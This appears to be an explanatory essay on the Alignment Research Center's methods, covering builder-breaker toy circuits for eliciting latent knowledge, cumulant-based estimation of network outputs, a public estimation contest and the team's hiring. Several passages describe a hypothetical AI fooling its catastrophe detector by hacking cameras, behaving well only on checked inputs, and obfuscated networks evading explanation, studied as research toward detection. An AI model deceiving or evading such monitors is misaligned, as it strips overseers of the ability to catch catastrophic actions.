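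Xu says that most of the proposals in the ELK report were potshots. The team thought one of them might work, and none did. He says researchers should typically work more precisely than that, so newcomers should be careful about taking the report as a model of daily work. With a potshot, nobody can tell what an algorithm like "train a model to imitate what a human would say" will do in the real world. Rejecting it therefore takes a lot of judgment about which failure stories are plausible, the same judgment that Shah said he couldn't reproduce. Toy cases let a researcher avoid some disputes about plausibility.

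### Two cameras and a diamond

The second mode should also end with a handful of decisions, but about toy cases. Xu reduces the example of the diamond in the vault to a Boolean circuit, which combines true-or-false values using AND, OR and NOT. The variable d is true when the diamond is there, and x and y are true when cameras x and y show a diamond. The variable hx is true when someone has hacked camera x to show a diamond, and hy is the equivalent for camera y. Then x = d OR hx, and y = d OR hy.

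The reporter has to report whether the diamond is there. Xu compares the direct translator, which outputs d, with two other rules. The rule "x AND y" outputs yes if both cameras show a diamond. The rule "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" outputs yes only if the diamond is there and nobody has hacked either camera.

| Diamond | Hacked cameras | "x AND y" | "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| there | none | yes | yes |
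| there | one | yes | no |
| there | both | yes | no |
| missing | none | no | no |
| missing | one | no | no |
| missing | both | yes | no |

The camera rule "x AND y" equals d OR (hx AND hy), so it is wrong only when the diamond is missing and someone has hacked both cameras. Suppose hackers control each camera 1% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there. If the two hacks are independent, the rule reports a missing diamond as present once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). If one break-in always gives the hackers both cameras, the rule makes this mistake once in 100 cases, as often as a single camera would.

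(Xu's essay originally had "x OR y" as the bad rule, until a reader pointed out the slip. In a case this small, a stranger can check the author's work.)

Xu asks whether "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" would also be acceptable, and leaves the question open. This cautious rule never reports a stolen diamond as safe, but it reports a safe diamond as missing whenever someone has hacked either camera. If the hacks are independent, this happens in 1.99% of the cases where the diamond is safe. The rule fails the ELK report's standard because it gives a plainly false answer when the true one is available. An owner who fears thieves more than false alarms might still want it. To choose between the rules, the researcher has to return to the first mode and decide what the reporter is for.

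Training on easy cases has the same problem here as in the ELK report, because all three rules give the same answer when nobody hacks a camera. One labeled example with a diamond and a hacked camera would eliminate the cautious rule, but eliminating "x AND y" would require a correctly labeled example of a theft in which both cameras were hacked.

Xu then makes the case harder. He adds ox and oy for blocked camera views and sets x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx, with a matching formula for y. A diamond behind two blocked cameras has no effect on either picture, so an algorithm that looks for whatever normally makes the cameras show a diamond might find "a diamond that at least one camera can see", which is slightly different from d. Xu also asks what to do if a larger circuit produces d, hx and hy, so that they are no longer independent. For example, if the diamond can only be lost to a thief who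 always hacks both cameras, the cameras always show a diamond and "x AND y" is true even after a theft.

In the extreme case, the two hacks are a single event, h, and both cameras show d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves both formulas unchanged, so an algorithm given only the circuit, without the names, has no basis for choosing the diamond over the hack. Labeled examples help a little. If people say "yes" when the diamond is there and nobody has hacked anything, the algorithm can rule out h, but not "d OR h", which just repeats what the cameras show.

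Xu takes this as a reason to ask what structure the toy case is missing, but he doesn't say what it is. Merging the hacks removed one piece of structure. In the original circuit, d affected both cameras and each hack affected only one, so an algorithm could look for a common cause. A real diamond also has weight, so a researcher might put a scale under it and add the reading to the circuit. But the breaker can let the same hack control the scale too, which restores the symmetry. The builder needs a difference between a diamond and a hack that remains no matter how many sensors the hacker controls.

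The other questions in this mode are mostly tests of consistency. Xu builds two toy versions of one real situation and checks that he wants the same thing in both. He also looks for local rules. If f(a) is what he wants in case a, he might conjecture that f(a AND b) = f(a) AND f(b), with similar rules for OR and NOT. Since "a AND b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", the rules should give the same answer for both. In the camera circuit, f could replace each hack with "false" and leave d alone, which turns both camera formulas into d. This choice of f satisfies all the rules, but the rules don't help identify which inputs are the hacks.

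A researcher is stuck in this mode when the rules contradict each other or add up to a proof that the task is impossible. Xu then advises going back to the real case to see whether it still looks solvable. Some problems are extremely hard in the worst case, but people often solve particular instances quickly because those instances have extra structure. The toy case may have left out such structure.

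### Stating an algorithm and breaking it

In the third mode, the researcher looks for one algorithm that gives the desired answer in every toy case without treating any of them specially. Xu asks how he knew what he wanted in one case, and whether he would want the same in a very similar one. If two cases call for different answers, he tries to describe a series of small changes that turns the first into the second, to see where the answer changes. He also checks whether a single toy case could stand for two real situations that need different treatment.

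His remaining question, which resembles Tao's step about property P, is whether all the cases share some feature that the algorithm crucially relies on. Xu compares this to a common problem in machine learning, where a complicated method does well only because it imitates a simple one, such as fitting a straight line, that would have done well alone.

Researchers can tell they are stuck when they have been handling two cases differently and can't see the connection. Xu suggests dividing the problem in two, finding a way in which both treatments turn out to be the same, or going back to the examples and thinking about them for longer.

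The fourth mode is usually much easier, since the researcher now has a precise algorithm and a precise idea of what it should do. Xu distrusts the feeling that an algorithm is "intuitively broken" and keeps working until he can state exactly why. He asks for more detail about the failing case and a more exact statement of the goal. If the algorithm also fails in a similar real situation, he looks for a toy version of that situation that breaks it too.

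Xu gives the example of a sorting algorithm that must use fewer than 2n log₂n comparisons on a list of n items. He says a researcher can probably tell whether an algorithm meets this target by trying it on the list 4, 2, 1, 3. A goal like "fast enough" would be harder to test.

The example works less well than he suggests. For four items, the limit is 16 comparisons. Selection sort, a slow method that repeatedly searches for the smallest remaining item, needs only 6, so it passes. It first exceeds the limit at 18 items, where it makes 153 comparisons against a limit of about 150. An exact goal makes the search easier, but a breaker can still miss a failure by choosing a case that is too small.

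Xu gives no detailed ELK examples of either mode, saying they would take too much context to write down. This is a serious gap in a lesson about proposing and breaking algorithms. The camera circuits are simple enough to give a rough idea of what he leaves out.

Suppose a builder proposes an algorithm that reports whichever input affects every camera. It correctly picks d both in the original circuit and when something may block the cameras, because in each case only the diamond affects both cameras. A breaker can change that by adding an ordinary shared power supply, p: x = (d OR hx) AND p, and y = (d OR hy) AND p. Now d and p both affect every camera, and the algorithm can't choose between them. The builder might exclude any input that can't make a camera show a diamond by itself, but that would exclude d too, since the cameras also need power. After a few minutes, the builder has learned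 that an input can affect every camera without being the diamond.

### Can a researcher extract the algorithm from intuition?

The third mode rests on Xu's ambitious claim that if a researcher can intuitively solve every case, their intuition must already be reliably running an algorithm that does so. On this view, the researcher only has to sharpen the intuition until it is unified and write down what it does.

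The claim is obviously true in one sense, since something in the researcher's head does produce the answers. But it is useful only if "every case" covers more than the few cases anyone has tried. Many different rules agree on any short list of cases, as all three rules do when nobody hacks a camera. The researcher's intuition would have to keep giving good answers in cases nobody has yet imagined, which are the ones a breaker will look for.

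The intuition also has to use only information that the algorithm will have. In Xu's last camera circuit, two cameras both read d OR h, and a person immediately says that the right answer is d because the letter d stands for "diamond". An algorithm working with the unlabeled circuit can't do this. Xu would presumably reply that the person hasn't solved that case from the circuit alone, and his question about missing structure suggests that he sees the problem. But a beginner could easily mistake knowledge of the labels for insight into the circuit.

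Even a reliable intuition might be impossible to write down. People recognize faces, for example, without being able to state the rule they use. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a large network trained to predict text learns to write, which gives a plausible model of how people learn to write books by reading them. Nobody had to state the rules of good writing first. ARC can't easily train a network to copy its researchers' judgments in the same way, because that would raise the ELK problem again.

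The extracted algorithm must also be fast enough to use. A person can solve a circuit with three inputs by checking all 8 combinations, but a circuit with 60 inputs has more than a billion billion, which is too many for this method to work.

Xu's claim works better as advice about where to look than as a guarantee. If a researcher confidently wants different things in two similar cases, there is probably a reason, and finding it may improve the algorithm. Tao gives mathematics students related advice in *On requests for career advice*. He thinks rigor should destroy bad intuition while clarifying good intuition, and that students should aim to reach the point where every informal argument naturally suggests a rigorous one. He thinks this takes a lot of practice, so a newcomer at ARC shouldn't expect to learn much from untrained intuition.

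### Choosing what to do next

Xu ends with tips, mostly about research taste. The most important is to be as specific as possible. He warns that real-world examples often only look concrete. "Suppose you have pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" specifies almost nothing about the pictures. Xu prefers a string of 1,000 bits, each recording whether a number is positive or negative. The 1,000 numbers are drawn from a bell-curve distribution with stated correlations between them. He calls the string a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1.

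Because the example is exact, anyone can start making calculations about it that nobody could make about the pictures of animals. If the numbers were uncorrelated, for instance, a dog would appear about once in a million billion strings, so an algorithm would almost never encounter one. If the first 50 numbers always had the same sign, half the strings would be dogs.

Xu also wants researchers to keep going when an example becomes tedious. He quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos, who said that John von Neumann would cheerfully plow through a horrible infinite series while searching for a counterexample, when many others would have started again with a different example.

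Before any long calculation, however, Xu asks what he hopes to learn from it. He thinks unguided exploration is seldom very useful, even when it is fun. Tao's advice page similarly suggests asking, before trying to prove a lemma (a minor result on the way to a larger one), how it would be used and whether a weaker version would be enough.

A commenter on Xu's essay objected that this advice would have kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*. Darwin spent five years exploring as a naturalist, basically for fun in the commenter's telling, and noticed the small differences between animals that led him toward natural selection. Michael Faraday did many of his electrical experiments because they seemed interesting. Both men succeeded, and nobody can count the naturalists who explored for five years and found nothing. Still, Xu wants researchers to know what type of object they are looking for and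 what conditions it must meet, so that they can put all their effort into finding one, and this assumes they can describe the object in advance. Darwin had no such description, and ARC often doesn't either, as Winer's admission about the word "mechanistic" shows.

*How To Choose A Subproblem*, which an ARC researcher wrote mainly for junior colleagues, agrees with Xu about toy cases and exact problem statements, but argues that people who advise junior researchers put too much weight on knowing in advance how information will be used. Plotting a graph can reveal too many different things to plan a response to each, yet it is often worth doing. The researcher also recalls being "absolutely convinced" early on that understanding one elaborate model from theoretical physics would solve everything, but it has never helped with anything since. Quick exploration is easy to defend without a plan,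 but Xu's question seems right for anything that will take days.

When there are several possible next steps, Xu usually prefers to try a little of each rather than follow one to the end. Ideas from one direction often help with another, and the researcher is less likely to spend weeks in a dead end. *How To Choose A Subproblem* warns that people can abandon a promising approach at the first setback when they should have tried to patch it. This mistake is easier to make when working on several ideas at once, because there is always another to turn to, and Xu offers no rule for when to stop switching.

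Finally, he expects to be able to point to concrete examples or algorithms as progress every few days or weeks, not just a feeling of understanding more. The same commenter thought this was wrong too, since Darwin made little obvious progress in the year or so between recognizing that breeders select animals and seeing how nature could do the same. Tao tells students that months often pass with no visible progress on a problem.

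Xu and Tao are partly measuring different things. A new counterexample would satisfy Xu even if the main problem looked no closer to a solution, and Tao also values patiently ruling out approaches that don't work. But Tao accepts a longer wait for progress, which Xu would treat as a warning sign. ARC has a practical reason to prefer the shorter timescale, because a researcher's visit would end before months had passed without visible progress.

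## Breaking mathematical estimates of what a network does

Later in 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu took the team's work in a more mathematical direction with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They asked whether there is a general way to estimate a quantity by reasoning from its definition, without proving the answer or measuring it. Mathematicians already do this informally. To predict how often twin primes such as 11 and 13 occur, they can start from how common primes are and treat "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent. That is reasonable until someone points out a connection, such as the fact that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, and then they have to revise the estimate.

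In this work, a breaker looks for a connection that the builder's estimate missed. The counterexample is a calculation that anyone can repeat, and this also affects whom ARC hires.

### Why ARC wants to estimate averages

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (Neyman et al., 2025) explains what these estimates have to do with alignment. It starts with a simple plan in which developers build a detector that outputs 1 if an AI's action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They search for situations in which the detector often outputs 1 and train the AI to behave differently in them. The detector's average output is the probability of a catastrophe, so the plan needs a way to estimate that average.

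Neyman and colleagues then give two ways the plan could fail. The first is that an AI smarter than the detector might fool it, as in the diamond example. ARC hopes to deal with this by explaining why the detector normally outputs 0 and flagging any case where it outputs 0 for an unusual reason, a method it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. The second is that catastrophes may be too rare to find by testing. Most of the team's recent work is about this problem.

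Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about 3 million. The second method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

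### An invented chain of estimates and counterexamples

A made-up example, much smaller than anything ARC works on, shows how the builder and breaker work. Let a be a random bit, equally likely to be 1 (true) or 0 (false). The builder wants to estimate how often a logical formula is true, and proposes that wherever AND joins two parts of the formula, their averages should be multiplied.

The breaker tries "a AND NOT a". Here, a and NOT a each have an average of 1/2, so the method gives 1/4. The true value is 0, because a bit is never both true and false.

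The builder responds by adding the covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The builder can find it without testing any inputs. NOT a equals 1 − a, so its covariance with a is minus the variance of a, or −1/4. The new estimate is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

The breaker now adds a second random bit, b, and defines c = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Knowing a reveals nothing about c, because b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of the other two pairs, so all three covariances are 0 and the repaired method estimates "a AND b AND c" as 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. But c is 0 whenever a and b are both 1, so the true value is again 0.

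The connection appears only when the builder considers all three bits at once:

| a | b | c | (a − 1/2)(b − 1/2)(c − 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/8 |

The average of the last column is −1/8. Adding this third-order term to the estimate gives 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.

The breaker can next make a, b and c independent and set d = a XOR b XOR c. Every group of three bits is independent, so the method gives 1/16 for "a AND b AND c AND d". The formula is true 1/8 of the time, so the builder needs a fourth-order term of +1/16. In general, if the builder decides in advance to stop at some order, the breaker can win by linking one more bit.

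Each repair also takes more computation than the last. Among 256 variables there are 32,640 pairs, about 2.8 million triples and about 175 million groups of four. The builder needs some reason to think the higher-order terms are small in the cases that matter.

A newcomer can check the XOR example in a minute and see which assumption failed. Unlike a failure story, the example doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is plausible. Deciding whether a network would ever contain such a circuit takes more judgment.

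### Cumulant propagation

The averages, covariances and third-order terms in this example are the first three orders of cumulants, numbers that describe how variables behave separately and together. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced cumulant propagation, which calculates these numbers one step at a time, for circuits that add and multiply. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are simple networks in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

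The calculation begins with inputs that follow independent bell curves, so their cumulants are known exactly. The algorithm uses exact rules to calculate the cumulants of the network's weighted sums from those of the inputs. ReLU is harder to handle, so the algorithm replaces it with a limited number of terms from a series of polynomials and drops cumulants above some order K. It repeats these steps for each layer, then returns the first-order cumulants as its estimates of the average outputs.

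Dropping the higher-order cumulants works for wide networks with random weights because each neuron adds up many small contributions. The sums roughly follow a bell curve, whose cumulants are 0 from the third order up. Someone who can choose the weights may be able to make the high-order terms matter, as they do in XOR.

Even with random weights, the most direct version of the algorithm fails. Its formula for the covariance of two neurons' outputs is a series in powers of the covariance of their inputs. For two different neurons in a network of width n, that input covariance is typically about 1/√n. At a width of 10,000 this is about 0.01, so the later terms quickly become negligible. But the algorithm also needs each neuron's variance (its covariance with itself), which stays around 1 however wide the network is, so cutting the series short leaves an error that extra width doesn't remove.

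Wu and colleagues fixed this by calculating the averages of powers of each neuron's output directly. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the next order. When they removed these fixes to check that they were necessary, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, as their analysis had predicted. A theorist had found the counterexample on paper and could then confirm it with an experiment, which was rarely possible in the ELK work.

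Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If they're right, a deeper network has to be wider for the same accuracy. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit.

### The matching sampling principle

The team judges these methods by comparing them with random sampling. Averaging a network's outputs over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, this means 10,000 runs and a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. If the matching sampling principle is true, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in the same time.

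*Competing with sampling* first states the principle in a form that its authors go on to break. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G. For every setting θ of the network's parameters, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, the estimator has three properties:

- G takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
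- The squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic.

The explanation could simply contain the answer. If π is the network's average output, G can copy it and have no error. This meets the conditions on length, time and error, but it explains nothing about how the network works.

The authors repaired the statement by giving the network a second input, c, which they call the context. Write μ(c) for the network's average output in context c, and v(c) for its variance there. The explanation has to be the same for every context, and the estimator must satisfy

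average over random c of (G − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over random c of v(c).

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, so a short explanation can't list the answer for each one. It has to contain something that helps in most of them, such as a description of the network's structure.

A stricter repair, requiring accuracy in every context, also has a counterexample. The context could be the code of a program that the network runs. G would then have to estimate the output of the worst possible program, using an explanation written before anyone chose that program. Averaging over contexts avoids this problem.

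The principle as stated is only that an explanation exists, but a developer also has to find it. Neyman and colleagues therefore propose a variant called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. They would consider even a doubled training cost well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

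They believe the principle because they think an unexpected average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but actually does so 49% of the time. Noticing the difference takes about 10,000 random samples. One possible cause is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation could describe. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to list the bits that matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations with much less work than sampling.

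### What "mechanistic" excludes

The team has no exact definition of "mechanistic", so *Competing with sampling* explains the word with an example. A network has n input bits, and an uninformative explanation of it suggests an average output of 0. The estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because only those 100 outputs are known and there is no structural reason to expect similar outputs from the other inputs. For a network with 20 input bits, that is about 0.0001.

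The sampling method is probably right that the network always outputs 1, but ARC requires the estimator to have an explanation of that fact before using it. If the fact is true, ARC expects a short explanation to exist. ARC requires an explanation because a deceptive AI might behave well on every input that anyone checks.

Winer's June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center extends the rule to a network's parts. If two neurons were correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. It also must not build a complicated object out of the network and treat that object's behavior on 100 samples as its average behavior.

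*Competing with sampling* offers "not random" as a rough guide to what "mechanistic" means, but a mechanistic estimator can make random choices as long as it doesn't treat the cases it checks as representative of the rest. In Winer's example of estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, it may choose at random which numbers to factor. Conversely, quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random inputs with carefully spread-out ones, but ARC doesn't count them as mechanistic because they still extrapolate from the inputs they test.

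ARC's researchers say their opinions about which methods qualify are strong enough to guide the work. An outsider can check an estimator's error and running time without ARC's help, but may therefore have to ask ARC whether the method qualifies.

### Random halfspaces and random networks

The team's first solved case involved random halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. The task is to estimate the fraction of all directions in n dimensions that lie inside all k random halfspaces. With 10 halfspaces, this fraction averages 1/1,024.

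ARC's algorithm adds the halfspaces one at a time. After adding each one, it finds the low-degree polynomial that best approximates the region so far. The degree is the largest d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε², so in 100 dimensions, competing with 10,000 samples requires degree 2. The obvious way to fit the polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. The team reduced this to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε² by writing the polynomials in a different form, compared with kn/ε² for sampling. Neyman and colleagues note that the algorithm is still too slow for extremely precise estimates, where 1/ε exceeds 2 to the power √n.

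The same approach worked for random logical formulas and for the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant, of matrices with random entries of 1 and −1. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) described the general method. These problems are all random, with no trained parameters, so they need no explanation π. They test whether mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling at all, but not whether anyone can find and use the structure that training creates.

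The results for random MLPs are closer to ARC's ultimate goal. Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth, their best algorithm needs less compute than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and the advantage applies only when the target error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

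The algorithm's advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues compared it with sampling that used about the same amount of computing, or 5,695 samples. For events with a probability below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing 0. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. This is encouraging for estimating the probability of catastrophes, although the networks were random and the "event" was only a neuron exceeding a threshold.

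In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Networks start training with random weights, so a method that works at that point might be updated after each training step. He expects the updating to be much harder. In 2025, the team was already studying networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail even there, because training may produce weights that make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC reported substantial progress but no full solution.

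### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Variations of sampling tended to do best, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* by AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest. Scores combined squared error with the amount of computation used, and lower was better. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) compiled the published methods with help from a language model. One team entered both a sampling-based algorithm, which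 scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, and a mechanistic one, which scored 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse.

Another contestant found an efficient way to rule out whole classes of methods. The contestant replaced one of an estimator's internal quantities with its true value and measured the new score. If the score didn't improve enough, there was no point in estimating that quantity better. A method that tracked only the averages and covariances at every layer would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ if it had their true values. The contestant ruled out 54 families of methods this way. Christiano also looks for counterexamples to whole classes of algorithms, but his failure stories can't show how much an algorithm would gain from a partial repair.

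For the second phase, the organizers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with the stated aim of making cumulant methods more competitive. This was consistent with ARC's theory, which predicts that its methods do better as width grows relative to depth. But because of the change, success in the second phase can't overturn the first-phase result. That result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and no contest could, because the principle is only that a good enough estimator exists.

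The new shape helped. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo reported a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ with a version of cumulant propagation, more than 200 times lower than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for sampling. The entry ranked 10th out of 139 at the time. The contestant chose the directions and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude wrote all the estimator code.

The same post lists 25 dead ends, most with a measurement and a reason. In one, 504aldo tried to reduce computation by summarizing older third-order cumulants, keeping only the terms in which some neuron appears more than once, which are the only terms the next step uses directly. This made the error 45 times larger, because later layers also depend on the terms that link three different neurons. A beginner could learn a lot about breaking algorithms from such a list.

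These scores come from a public leaderboard, but AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by rerunning each team's final entry on unseen networks. The winners were due to be announced on November 15, but the organizers do not appear to have released a final ranking by early December.

ARC offered separate prizes for algorithmic ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* said ARC was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimized by language models. A contestant could therefore top the leaderboard without teaching ARC much about estimation.

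### A conjecture that an AI disproved

The team's most instructive counterexample so far came from an AI. For about six months in 2026, ARC's researchers and visitors worked on a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture behind this version just as they were about to publish their paper.

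ARC's stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. After m samples, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/m, so adding up its errors for every m gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. This sum grows without limit, though slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million terms. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which requires its error to fall slightly faster than 1/m.

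This small improvement interested ARC because, unlike "mechanistic", it has an exact definition. If such estimators always existed, researchers could ask AI systems to search for them without first explaining what "mechanistic" means. The improvement had a known weakness as a proxy for "mechanistic", since quasi-Monte Carlo methods often achieve it too. Still, ARC had found mechanistic estimators with finite totals for several problems, including random logical formulas.

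The AI's counterexample involves long chains of random functions. It directly disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up a value. Extending it to ordinary computing time may require a further assumption, so Hilton and colleagues call their main conjecture "very likely false". They checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

Lean could confirm that the counterexample was valid, but Hilton and colleagues had to understand it well enough to decide whether it exploited a loophole in their wording or exposed a fundamental obstacle. They concluded that the obstacle was fundamental and largely stopped this line of work. They didn't think it refuted the matching sampling principle itself, and their confidence in the principle fell only slightly.

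The project took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since moved more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. Exact problems are useful for training because they give newcomers clear feedback, but this episode suggests they may soon be the problems newcomers have least reason to solve by hand.

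### Doubts within ARC

ARC's researchers also look for failures in their own agenda. Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi wrote a sequence of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, which ARC announced on its blog. According to Winer, the sequence came out before work on the matching sampling principle sped up, so it leaves out much of what the team now considers central. But the newer work has not closed the largest gap. After the results on random MLPs, Winer admitted that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about structure.

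The team's best guess is that an explanation of a network should work like a compressed description of it. Winer, who calls his thoughts on this half-baked, gives the example of AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reconstruct the whole network. That description is very short, but using it takes a huge amount of computing, so he suggests supplementing it with longer programs that run faster. If a description accounts for everything unusual about a network, the rest should look random, and the methods for random networks might then apply.

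Obfuscation poses a more basic problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no method that examined only the finished network could explain it, so the scrambled network would be a counterexample to any such method.

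ARC's reply is to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This is why "train and explain" gives the explaining algorithm access to the training process. This answers the objection as stated, but gives up on explaining networks whose training nobody recorded. It also assumes that the algorithm can find structure as fast as training creates it. *Competing with sampling* itself says it is unclear whether a process with enough time to create structure always leaves enough time to find the matching compressed description.

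Other parts of the plan are less developed. Winer can't say how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture, so a breaker has nothing definite to attack. Work on it is mostly on hold, so there is currently no solution to the problem of an AI that fools its detector.

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he divided the agenda into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which "train and explain" depends on, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labor obsolete.

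This is lower than the 25–50% he gave in 2021 for finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story, but the two estimates are for different outcomes, and only the newer one has a deadline. He still considers the work worthwhile because he thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

Christiano also said that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will realize it within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). Work on the matching sampling principle is unlikely to reveal that failure, since failing to find an estimator doesn't prove that none exists. The second bet is easier to test. If the team still can't explain one small trained network by then, that would be strong evidence against the bet.

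## Whom the team hires and how it tests them

As ARC's counterexamples changed from stories to calculations, it began to look for different people. In its early 2022 hiring notice, ARC encouraged people to apply "most of all" if they were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. Applicants didn't need a research background, and they could practice by entering the ELK contest, since ARC thought attempting the problem was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace".

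By June 2023, the team had spent about a year on *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and follow-up work, and it kept running into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Alignment Research Center therefore wanted more people with a strong theoretical background, even if they had never worked on alignment. In its 2026 job listings, the center asks for mathematics even more firmly.

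| Round | Academic background | What else counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, ARC | None required, though broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science helps | Excitement about proposing algorithms and counterexamples comes first. Creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, and long thought about alignment also help |
| June 2023, ARC | More need for mathematics, physics or computer science | Excitement about alignment. A research record is not required |
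| Summer 2026, MATS | Mathematics, at the level of a strong undergraduate major at a top-20 university | Productive research without formal problem statements is essential |
| Autumn 2026, MATS | Mathematics, physics or computer science, at a similar level | Good technical communication and interest in ARC's wider agenda are essential. Work without formal problem statements is preferred |
| November 2026, ARC | A strong theoretical background, which most successful candidates have | Experience with empirical machine learning is a plus |

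The 2022 notice mentions counterexamples three times. ARC hoped applicants would be excited about them, would already have a few ideas, even bad ones, for breaking ELK proposals, and would know enough mathematics to borrow test cases from it. ARC doesn't use the word in the criteria in its later notices. MATS's autumn listing uses it to describe a task for people who have already been admitted.

A likely reason is that mathematical training better predicts how well someone will do the newer work than the older work. An ordinary résumé doesn't show whether someone can tell a good story about an AI that hijacks a camera. But an estimate that fails when three bits are linked is a mathematical mistake, and anyone who has written proofs has spent years testing claims against awkward cases. The training is still an imperfect guide, because students mostly test claims that somebody else has made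 precise.

An applicant's branch of mathematics seems to matter less. When a reader of the 2023 notice asked what kind of physics would be useful, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered that probability theory, computational complexity and discrete mathematics came up often, but applicants only had to be able to learn them as needed. A few of the team's topics, such as permanents, also appear in quantum field theory, but ARC didn't consider that a strong reason to prefer physicists. Winer came from statistical physics.

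### Essential for one cohort, preferred for the next

MATS has published several versions of its page about ARC. In one, MATS calls the ability to do productive research without formal problem statements essential, explaining that ARC's researchers often have to search for the right formalization or work on problems whose precise goal isn't clear. In another, MATS lists this ability as preferred and omits the explanation. Neither version is dated.

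MATS apparently updated the staff biographies and left the criteria alone, so the staff titles are a misleading guide to when the criteria were written. The version with "essential" gives Hilton's title as vice president of research, which suggests a date after Christiano's return in August 2026. An older copy from MATS has the same criteria, word for word, but lists Hilton as executive director.

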